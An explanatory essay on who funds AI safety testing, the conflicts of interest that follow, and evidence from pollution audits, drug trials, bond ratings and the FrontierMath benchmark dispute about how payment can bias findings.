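# Who pays for AI safety testing: funding, conflicts of interest and the credibility of outside benchmarks

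## Who tests AI systems, who pays, and what independence means

AI safety testing measures what an AI model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, do a large part of this work themselves. Outside testers do the rest: hired firms, nonprofits funded by donations, government institutes, university groups and a few individuals who fund their own work. Anyone who tests a model they neither built nor own is a third-party evaluator. All testers need money and access to the model, and for third-party evaluators, the developer often controls one or both.

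Suppose a developer releases a chatbot, and the same week an outside group publishes a safety score showing that the model refused 96 of 100 requests for help with dangerous biology. A hospital manager considering buying the chatbot wants to know whether to believe the score. She cannot rerun the test, and a year of using the chatbot for discharge letters will not tell her whether it would help someone grow a pathogen. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after buying it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI models, whose buyers use published scores as proxies for capabilities they cannot assess directly. The manager therefore has to judge the tester, which requires knowing what kind of test it was, how the group got access to the model, who paid, and who could have stopped the group from publishing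 a worse score.

### Four kinds of test

The 96 came from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same 100 requests, which makes the test easy to repeat and the models easy to compare. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) account of its first year of work, describes a common way to grade longer answers. A language model grades them against an expert-written rubric, and the institute calibrates those grades against human ones. The paper also warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

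A capability evaluation measures how much a model can do when the tester tries hard to get its best performance. AISI, for example, hides a piece of text (a "flag") in a target computer and gives the model software tools to find it. The tester's prompts, tools and effort are called elicitation, and the result depends heavily on them. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with internet access and a few hundred attempts. AISI conceded that it was far from being able to claim that its tests showed the most a model could do.

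In red-teaming, people play the attacker. An expert may probe whether a model helps with each step of a particular crime, or may give it a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. AISI found this more revealing than automated tests but much more expensive, so it usually ran each scenario only once. A red team that breaks a safeguard shows that it can fail, but finding nothing shows less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

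An audit examines the organisation as well as the model. The auditor checks records, technologies and claims to determine whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more, though they describe these figures as very uncertain. Brundage and several of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote AI auditing, so they have some interest in the demand for audits, but that gives them no obvious reason to overestimate the cost.

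None of the four certifies that a system is safe. AISI thought the science was not developed enough for that, and the manager can draw conclusions from the 96 only about the 100 requests.

### Who the testers are

At a Stanford workshop in 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice as "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside testers can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement expertise. Outsiders may have the credibility that a developer's own team lacks, but they often don't have the team's access.

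The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of tester. Individual cases differ.

| Tester | Money | Access to the model | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer's budget | Full access from inside | The developer decides, and reports its tests at release in a document known as a system card |
| Hired company | A fee from the developer (the client-pays model) | Whatever the contract grants, usually an interface to the model | Contract terms that outsiders rarely see |
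| Donor-funded nonprofit | Gifts and grants, sometimes with free model use | The public interface, or early access by invitation | Its own decision for public models; an agreement with the developer for early access |
| Government institute | Public money | The public interface, or early access that developers mostly grant voluntarily | Its own decision, within any agreement with the developer and the limits of national security |
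| University group | Salaries and research grants, sometimes with company funds or credits | Mostly the public interface | Its own decision, within the developer's terms of use |
| Self-funded individual or firm | Savings or business income | The public interface, at the normal price | Its own decision, within the developer's terms of use |

The second and third rows are similar in that developers control the terms whether they pay an evaluator or merely invite one, as Kalkar and colleagues observe. Testers in the last two rows need no invitation, but they have less protection than the table suggests. Researchers who probe a model can lose their accounts or face legal threats, and speakers at the Stanford workshop called for a legal "safe harbor" for them.

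Self-funded testing can be cheap if the test is narrow. Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, spent $245.99 running the models for *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks that covers eleven systems from other companies. It took no credits, discounts or early access from any vendor, but it disclosed a commercial interest because some of the eleven systems belong to its competitors.

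Public money does not guarantee control over a test either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running a model. The paper also covers twelve African evaluation projects, in which teams that designed a test without controlling the computing, funding or model access behind it never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and the researchers graded independence themselves, but the pattern is a reason not to count everyone who takes part in a test as an independent tester.

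### Levels of access

Most outside testers have black-box access, which lets them only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels above this. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it produces before it answers or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access exposes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the architecture and the intermediate computations, and may let the tester alter them. Each level includes the one below. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers material such as training data, source code, internal documents and "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have few or no safety restrictions.

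These differences bear on the 96. A refusal through the public interface shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not what information the model has or what it would output if the safeguard failed. Testing a helpful-only version is the natural way to find out. A black-box tester may not even know which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have changed models during an evaluation, or swapped in weaker versions when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators.

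The timing of access also matters. Some groups have black-box access through a private interface before release, and others only through the product on sale. Only the early testers can warn anyone before the launch, and they rarely get more than a few weeks.

The highest level of access is employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks. An evaluator who works inside a developer with this access is an embedded evaluator. Only at this level can an outsider observe how a company uses its own models. But evaluators depend on the developer for any access beyond the public interface, which anyone with an account can use. The developer can withdraw that additional access unless a law or contract prevents it.

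### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is an interest that could sway an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does, so saying that an evaluator has one is not an accusation of wrongdoing. Conflicts of interest in AI testing take four forms.

The familiar conflict of interest is financial. The evaluator earns fees from the developer, sells it other services, or owns its shares. A financial interest can also push a score down, as when a firm tests its competitors' products. Some other professions limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from any one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay under 15 percent, and eleven to stay under 10. Brundage and colleagues suspect there are too few leading developers for such limits to work unchanged, unless evaluators also find clients elsewhere.

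An evaluator can have an access-based conflict of interest without being paid. If its next project depends on early access to the next model, it may lose that access by writing a damaging report, even if no one makes a threat. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who rely on industry's computing and models, and who feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them. This kind of conflict is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in financial accounts.

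Social conflicts come from familiarity. People who test models and people who build them belong to the same small field and change jobs within it, so an evaluator may be judging the work of a former colleague or a future employer. Financial auditing deals with this partly through cooling-off periods, which bar people from moving between the auditor and the company for a time. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for AI too, but admit that long ones might exclude too many of the few people who can do the work.

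An ideological conflict arises when an evaluator has a stake in a particular view of the world. Someone who has argued for years that AI could cause a catastrophe has reason to look for signs of one and to read ambiguous results as alarming, while someone who has called such fears overblown has reason to do the opposite. Evaluators' convictions also affect which tests they run. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current American proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and neglect everyday harms. They would bar evaluators from deciding which risks deserve regulation, and they leave the handling of political and ideological conflicts to further research. Ideological conflicts are probably the hardest kind to remedy, because an evaluator can return a fee or sell its shares but cannot easily give up an opinion.

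### Independence in fact, independence in appearance, and competence

Accountants distinguish independence in fact, which means being free of undue influence, from independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable, informed outsider would see the evaluator as free of it. An evaluator can have either without the other. One that takes a developer's fee may report exactly what it found, though outsiders can't be sure that it did. Another may have no apparent financial conflict, but its staff may tone down a paragraph to spare a friend.

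The hospital manager can see only whether a tester appears independent. Rules on auditors give appearance a lot of weight for this reason. They treat a client's fees as "material" if the fees could reasonably be seen as a threat to independence, even without proof that they changed anything. The same reasoning supports public registers of evaluators' ties and shareholdings, which give outsiders something to check even though they can't make anyone honest.

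Independence does not make a tester competent. Suppose a university group with no ties to any developer tries a few simple prompts, sees the model fail, and reports that it cannot do the task. If a patient user with better tools could get it to succeed, the group has published a false reassurance in good faith. A developer's own team has a conflict of interest, but it is often in the best position to get the right answer because it has more computing power, more time and a full view of the model. When that team reports a serious flaw in its own product, the conflict makes the report more credible, since the company had good reason to keep quiet.

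By Adan and colleagues' definition, an independent evaluation requires freedom to judge and publish, the ability to run and repeat the tests, and enough continuity to keep testing. This is a sensible list of what an evaluator needs, but it can mislead as a definition. A reader who hears that an evaluation was "not independent" will suspect a developer's influence, when the evaluator may only have run out of computing time.

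### An evaluator that takes no money but needs early access

A hypothetical nonprofit is funded by grants and accepts no fees from developers. METR, a donor-funded group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, is a real organisation of broadly this type, but the details here are invented. The nonprofit wants to test a model three weeks before release. The developer agrees, provides a private interface and free use of the model, and asks to see the draft report so it can remove trade secrets.

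On fees the nonprofit is clean. Free use of the model is in-kind support, however, meaning help other than money, and Adan and colleagues would say that it gives the nonprofit only partial control over its resources, since the provider can withdraw it. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs. (Whether the donors have interests of their own is another question.)

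The same researchers ask whether an evaluator can choose its targets without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue testing from one model to the next, and test aggressively without risking its access. Before release, our nonprofit fails the first test because the developer chose to let it in. It only partly passes the second because the developer can strike out trade secrets. That right is much narrower than a right to delay the report or edit its conclusions, but a developer could interpret it too broadly. The nonprofit fails the third and fourth because the developer decides whether to invite it back, and the harshest report is the most likely to lose it that invitation. Turning down fees has no effect on the social and ideological forms either, since half the staff may have come from the developer and all of them may share a view about where AI is heading.

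The nonprofit may still be independent in fact, with every finding in the report just as the testers wrote it, but the manager can't tell. The nonprofit could publish the terms of access and list the changes that the developer requested. It could also repeat its main tests through the public interface after release, when it no longer needs an invitation, and let others do the same. Matching results would be decent evidence that the early report was sound, though a mismatch would be harder to interpret because the developer may have changed the model in the meantime.

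## How payment can change a finding, and the evidence that it does

The nonprofit in the last example took no fee. Suppose instead that the developer pays a testing firm to find out how often its new chatbot refuses requests for help with dangerous biology, and the firm reports 96 refusals in 100 requests. Every number in the report is correct, but the developer may still have influenced the result at several points between hiring the firm and the report's publication, without asking anyone to write anything false.

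### From commission to publication

The developer chooses the assessor before testing starts. It can read past reports from several firms and hire the one that wrote the mildest. That firm may sincerely think that elaborate attacks on a chatbot are unrealistic, but the developer still gets a mild report, and the other firms learn what kind of report wins contracts. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

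The contract then sets the scope. It may limit the test to requests in English, or to the plain chatbot and not the version that can search the web. The developer usually knows where its product is weak, and it can exclude those parts by citing cost, which is sometimes the real reason. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

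The contract also sets how much time the tester has, which limits the effort that can go into elicitation. A tester with five days tries the obvious prompts, but with two months the same tester can build tools, study the failures and try again. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer on a test of dangerous skills but less useful on a test of programming. A developer that wants its product to look both safe and capable therefore gains from giving testers little time to test the dangerous skills and plenty to test the useful ones.

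Someone also has to decide which runs count. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so scores vary slightly when a test is repeated. Suppose the chatbot refuses any given request with a probability of 93 percent. A run of 100 requests then produces 93 refusals on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. If the developer pays for five runs and publishes the best, the published score will average about 96. Dave and colleagues give a general approximation: the best of N trials is about μ + σ√(2 ln N), where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. The formula overestimates the best score when N is small, giving nearly 98 for five runs, but it shows that the gain keeps growing with the number of trials, though ever more slowly.

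A developer can also choose among versions of a model. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, according to research by Singh and colleagues that Dave and colleagues cite. The variants were different models, so gaps between their scores would reflect real differences as well as luck. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites his remark as an example of benchmarks serving as marketing. LeCun was describing the developer's own selection of results, so the case is not evidence about hired evaluators, but a developer that pays for tests can select among them in the same way.

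A report can describe the same data as "the chatbot refused nearly all dangerous requests" or "the chatbot gave dangerous help four times in a hundred". Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem" in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. If a report finds that a model does something under certain conditions, worried readers notice what the model did, while sceptical readers notice the conditions. A client who comments on a draft can change its emphasis without changing any facts, for example by asking for the conditions to be moved from a footnote to the opening sentence.

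Once the report is finished, the developer may delay it until after the launch, quote two sentences of it in a system card, or never publish it. If the developer commissions three firms and releases only the report it likes, the published evidence can be skewed even if all three firms did careful work. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

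The prospect of repeat work can influence all of these decisions, including those the evaluator makes alone. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who need steady work from the companies they assess have a reason to assess them favourably.

### A simple incentive model

A simple model can illustrate when the prospect of repeat work should matter. Its numbers are invented, and the evaluator in it cares only about money.

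The evaluator has found something bad. It can report the finding plainly, or it can shade the report by any of the means above. Plain reporting raises the chance of losing the client by p. An evaluator that loses the client gives up a yearly profit of f, starting next year. Future money is worth less than money today, and the discount factor d expresses by how much. With d = 0.8, a dollar next year is worth 80 cents now, a dollar the year after is worth 64 cents, and so on. The lost profits add up to f × d + f × d² + f × d³ and onwards, which comes to f × d/(1−d). The expected cost of honesty is therefore

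p × f × d/(1−d).

Shading has a cost too, because someone may discover it. If the chance of exposure is q and the evaluator would then lose a reputation worth R, the expected cost of shading is

q × R.

Let f be $1 million, p be 0.3 and d be 0.8. The client is then worth $4 million in future profits, and honesty costs $1.2 million. If R is $10 million, shading costs $0.5 million when q is 0.05 and $2 million when q is 0.2. An evaluator that counted only money would shade the report in the first case and tell the truth in the second. The two costs are equal when q is 0.12.

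The size of R depends largely on how many other clients the evaluator has. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), a classic accounting paper, makes a similar argument. An auditor who already knows a client's business can earn more from that client than from a typical new one. The auditor loses this extra income if the client leaves, so the client has some power over the auditor. But an auditor who cheats for one client risks the income from all the others. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, since they have more to lose and rely less on any single client.

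The model can reproduce this. Suppose that exposure would cost the evaluator half of its other clients, each worth the same $4 million.

| Other clients | Loss of reputation (R) | Chance of exposure at which shading costs as much as honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | 60% |
| 5 | $10 million | 12% |
| 20 | $40 million | 3% |

Even a small risk of discovery keeps an evaluator with twenty other clients honest, but an evaluator with only one other client profits from slanting its findings unless discovery is more likely than not.

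Accounting research offers some support for the optimistic side of this argument. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) began with 6,747 American companies audited by the largest accounting firms. Even the largest client made up less than 0.2 percent of the sales its firm audited nationally, but an average client made up about 8 percent of the sales its local office audited. If dependence on fees makes auditors lenient, the leniency should appear in offices with one dominant client.

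Reynolds and Francis therefore picked out 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow and checked which had received a "going concern" warning, an auditor's statement of substantial doubt that the company will stay in business for another year. Clients that were large relative to the auditor's office received more warnings. They also had less freedom in the accounting estimates that companies can use to manage their reported profits. Reynolds and Francis suggest that auditors are afraid of failing with a famous client, because it does more damage to their name and leads to bigger lawsuits. In the model, a large client raises R as well as f.

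The study had no independent measure of which companies deserved a warning, so it relied on statistical controls for financial health. It also assumed that auditors were objective about their smaller clients. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the accounting firms in the study, and he submitted the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission while it was considering a ban on consulting work for audit clients. The professorship is the kind of tie the paper studies, though neither fact makes the analysis wrong.

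The Enron scandal followed shortly afterwards. The energy company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. One disaster cannot refute an average over thousands of companies, but it shows that fear for reputation sometimes fails to keep auditors honest where the most is at stake. Koivula and Tlaie also write that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias in management's favour, which is too strong given what Reynolds and Francis found.

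### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers can't tell whether auditors skew their reports without knowing what an honest report would have contained. They can rarely know this for financial audits, but they can for pollution audits, because someone else can measure the same chimney again.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and files a report with the regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator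 could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

The plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. At such prices, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

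The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put roughly half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
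- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants stayed under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of those plants as well, so they could compare how accurate the reports were under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles. They placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading would pass without standing out. The back-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system cut this overreporting by 23 points, or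 about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 points less often at plants under the new system. So the new system did not simply attract better auditors. This result also counts against a pessimistic view in psychology, discussed by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial whatever the rules. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

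The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together and their sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

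The full 29 points also can't be attributed to client payment alone, because the old system combined it with low fees and very little checking. False reporting continued under the new system, whose auditors put 39 percent of particle readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

### Drug trials

There are far more cases in medicine than in Gujarat, but sponsors were not assigned at random. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has collected the research on whether company funding is associated with favourable results. Lundh and four colleagues published the latest version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017. It draws on 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies run or paid for, wholly or in part, by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors.

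Sponsored studies reported favourable results on efficacy 1.27 times as often as other studies, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Favourable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as common in sponsored studies. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made favourable findings either rarer or much more common.

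The reviewers also looked for an explanation in the studies' methods and mostly found none. They compared how the studies assigned patients to treatments, whether they concealed the assignment, how well they followed patients up and whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies were no worse on any of these, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a study from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane concludes that there is a bias which the standard checklists for assessing trials don't catch.

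One possible source is the choice of question. A company can run a sound trial and still get a favourable result by testing its drug against a low dose of a rival. The choice of scope in the chatbot contract is similar. Wording also seems to matter. Sponsored studies drew conclusions that matched their own results less often than other studies did (a ratio of 0.83), although only six papers looked at this.

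Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, so a company may prefer to pay for those it expects to succeed. Sponsored trials would then favour its products more often even if the money influenced nobody. The review cannot separate this selection from bias, so 1.27 describes the difference between sponsored and other studies, not necessarily the effect of the sponsor's money.

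### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, which is a loan that investors can trade. Investors used to pay for these grades. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies graded the same bonds under different payment models.

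*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings tended to be higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

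The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. In the journal version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. The agency or the issuer had the most to gain from those bonds, which suggests that the rise came from the conflict of interest rather than a change in S&P's general standards.

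The study compares two agencies but does not establish which was right. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, in which case its new ratings were better. Knowing how many of the bonds later defaulted would help to settle that. The result fits with a later comparison by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, of an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

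Having investors pay for credit ratings instead of issuers can replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital in reserve against bonds with poor ratings. If they want the higher return that risky bonds offer, they benefit from a generous rating, as the issuer does.

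### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluation of leading AI models typically happens when a developer opts in or commissions and pays for it. Koivula and Tlaie add that many assessors are small organisations, so they can easily become dependent on one AI company. Some may employ people who still own shares in a developer they used to work for, because employees often cannot sell such shares for some time. Developers also benefit from a good score because buyers cannot judge the product for themselves. It is therefore reasonable to expect some bias in paid AI evaluations, though it could be larger or smaller than in Gujarat because the two settings differ.

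The most obvious difference is the number of clients. The regulator in Gujarat oversees about 20,000 plants, and hundreds of those in the trial's two regions needed an audit every year. An evaluator that specialises in the most advanced AI models has a handful of possible clients, which puts it near the top row of the table above. It can hardly build the large and varied clientele that DeAngelo proposes as a remedy.

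Scarcity can work in the evaluator's favour too. If only a few groups can test a model for a certain danger, a developer that dismisses one of them may struggle to replace it, which lowers p. But the evaluator needs the developer more, because it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, while the developer can release the model without an outside test unless a law requires one. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

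Methods for testing AI are also less settled than those for measuring pollution. The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the unit was not in dispute. There is no comparable agreement on how hard a tester should push an AI model. Two honest firms could test the same chatbot and report 96 refusals and 80, because one of them tried cleverer prompts. A firm that deliberately tried less hard would be hard to distinguish from one that chose a simpler method, which lowers q, the chance of exposure. Settled methods would make the cruder forms of shading easier to catch, but the drug trials suggest that they would not remove the problem.

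Public re-testing pushes q the other way. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can repeat the test and compare the scores, provided the firm has published its 100 requests, its prompts and its grading rules. An evaluator that expects this has a reason to be careful before it publishes. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs of such an effect. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants, apparently because they had learned that someone might check their work.

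For AI, this protection covers only what a person can test through the public interface, on a model that hasn't changed since the evaluation. A single report may therefore contain both a refusal rate that a student could check in a day and a statement about internal safeguards that no outsider can ever check. A false refusal rate is more likely to be exposed, so readers need a different reason to trust the statement about safeguards.

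The payer's preference is also less clear in AI. A polluting plant always prefers a low reading, but an AI developer may be pleased by an alarming one, because a model that can break into computers or carry out a deceptive plan is evidently powerful. Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat frightening results, for instance by choosing which ones to feature in their system cards. In the model above, an "adverse" report is simply one that the client dislikes, so readers have to work out which results the client would dislike. A company might want its chatbot to look harmless to the hospitals that buy it and its next model to look capable to investors.

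No published study seems to have measured how sponsorship affects AI evaluations, although the literature is new and scattered, so one could exist. The closest is a simulation by Dave and colleagues in which repeated submissions inflate published scores. A simulated provider called Apex gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average, while its spending on safety fell slightly. These numbers follow from the simulation's rules, and the researchers chose a setting with no reporting delay, the one most favorable to score inflation. They also outlined a study of benchmark sponsorship but did not run it. The simulation can show how score inflation could affect a market, but not how often real evaluators slant their reports.

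Repeating the Gujarat trial with AI developers would be difficult. Even 473 plants were too few to separate the effects of the four parts of the new system, and there are far fewer leading AI models to test in a year. If some developers wanted reassuring results and others wanted impressive ones, the biases might also cancel out, and a study could find no average effect even though payment had changed many individual reports.

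The bond study suggests a more practical design. Researchers could follow two evaluators that regularly test the same models and see whether their results diverge or converge when one starts charging developers. They could also run an experiment in which many small teams test the same released model on the same tasks, and arrange for the developer to pay a random half of the teams. Differences in scores and wording between the paid and unpaid teams would show whether payment affects how testers work. The experiment would not cover what happens before and after testing, when a developer picks the firm, writes the contract and decides which reports to release.

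## When a developer pays for a benchmark: the FrontierMath case

Epoch AI, a research institute, built FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest can take much longer. A program checks each answer, so nobody has to judge a written proof. The benchmark measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but it is a useful case because Epoch has described much of its contract with OpenAI, and outsiders rarely see such terms.

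### From the commission to the dispute

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. These details come from Epoch's January 2025 account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. More than 60 mathematicians helped create the problems.

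Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the announcement but did not get permission until just before OpenAI presented its next model, o3. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore named no sponsor.

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and reported that it had solved 25.2 percent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the broadcast that o3 reached this score with settings that let it use a lot of computing power. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not yet say that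 OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

In January, a contractor using the name Meemi complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Meemi argued that people deciding whether to work on a benchmark should know whether it could help a company build more capable AI. A TechCrunch article, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), brought the complaint to a wider audience.

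Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He also revealed that OpenAI had only verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose the business arrangement and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered a question about this when Meyer (2025) wrote *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* for Fortune.

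The critics objected to who paid for the benchmark, who owned the problems, who could see them and who ran the test. These complaints are easier to assess separately.

### Who paid

A sponsor could steer a benchmark towards the kinds of problem its models handle well, or ask for a test so hard that its next model's progress looks dramatic. The critics produced no evidence that OpenAI did either.

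The secrecy harmed the contributors, some of whom could not consider the sponsor when deciding whether to take part. The contract only partly excuses this. Besiroglu said that it had barred Epoch AI from revealing who the funder was and what data the funder could see. But Epoch told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, though it acknowledged that it had been free to tell them all.

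Readers of the o3 announcement also needed to know that OpenAI had the benchmark's answers. They saw its reported score of 25 percent in December but did not learn this until January. OpenAI gave permission to be named as the benchmark's funder just as it had a score to advertise. That timing looks bad, but the public record does not show why OpenAI waited.

### Who owned the problems

OpenAI owns the 300 problems, an arrangement Epoch describes as typical of commissioned work. The contract lets Epoch test any model on the problems and publish the scores, so it does not give OpenAI the power to stop Epoch from testing rival models or publishing a poor result. Epoch later published a score for o3 far below OpenAI's own.

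However, Epoch cannot share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI can therefore prevent other developers from studying the material it has, and outside mathematicians from checking the answers. Nobody has shown that it has refused such a request. Most of this secrecy would have been necessary under any owner, because any developer's model might train on a problem once it is public.

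### Who could see them

Access to the solutions created the most serious risk. OpenAI could have trained o3 on them, in which case the score would have measured memorization. It could also have run several versions of the model on the problems and kept the best one, which would have inflated the score even if no problem entered the training data. The verbal promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training.

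OpenAI's own denial was broader. Nat McAleese, an employee, wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 "at all". Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

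No one has shown that OpenAI trained or tuned a model on the problems, but an outsider could not have confirmed McAleese's denial, because the evidence would be inside the company. But Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, was correct when she alleged on X in January 2025 that OpenAI had privileged access. Epoch now describes that access as "exclusive".

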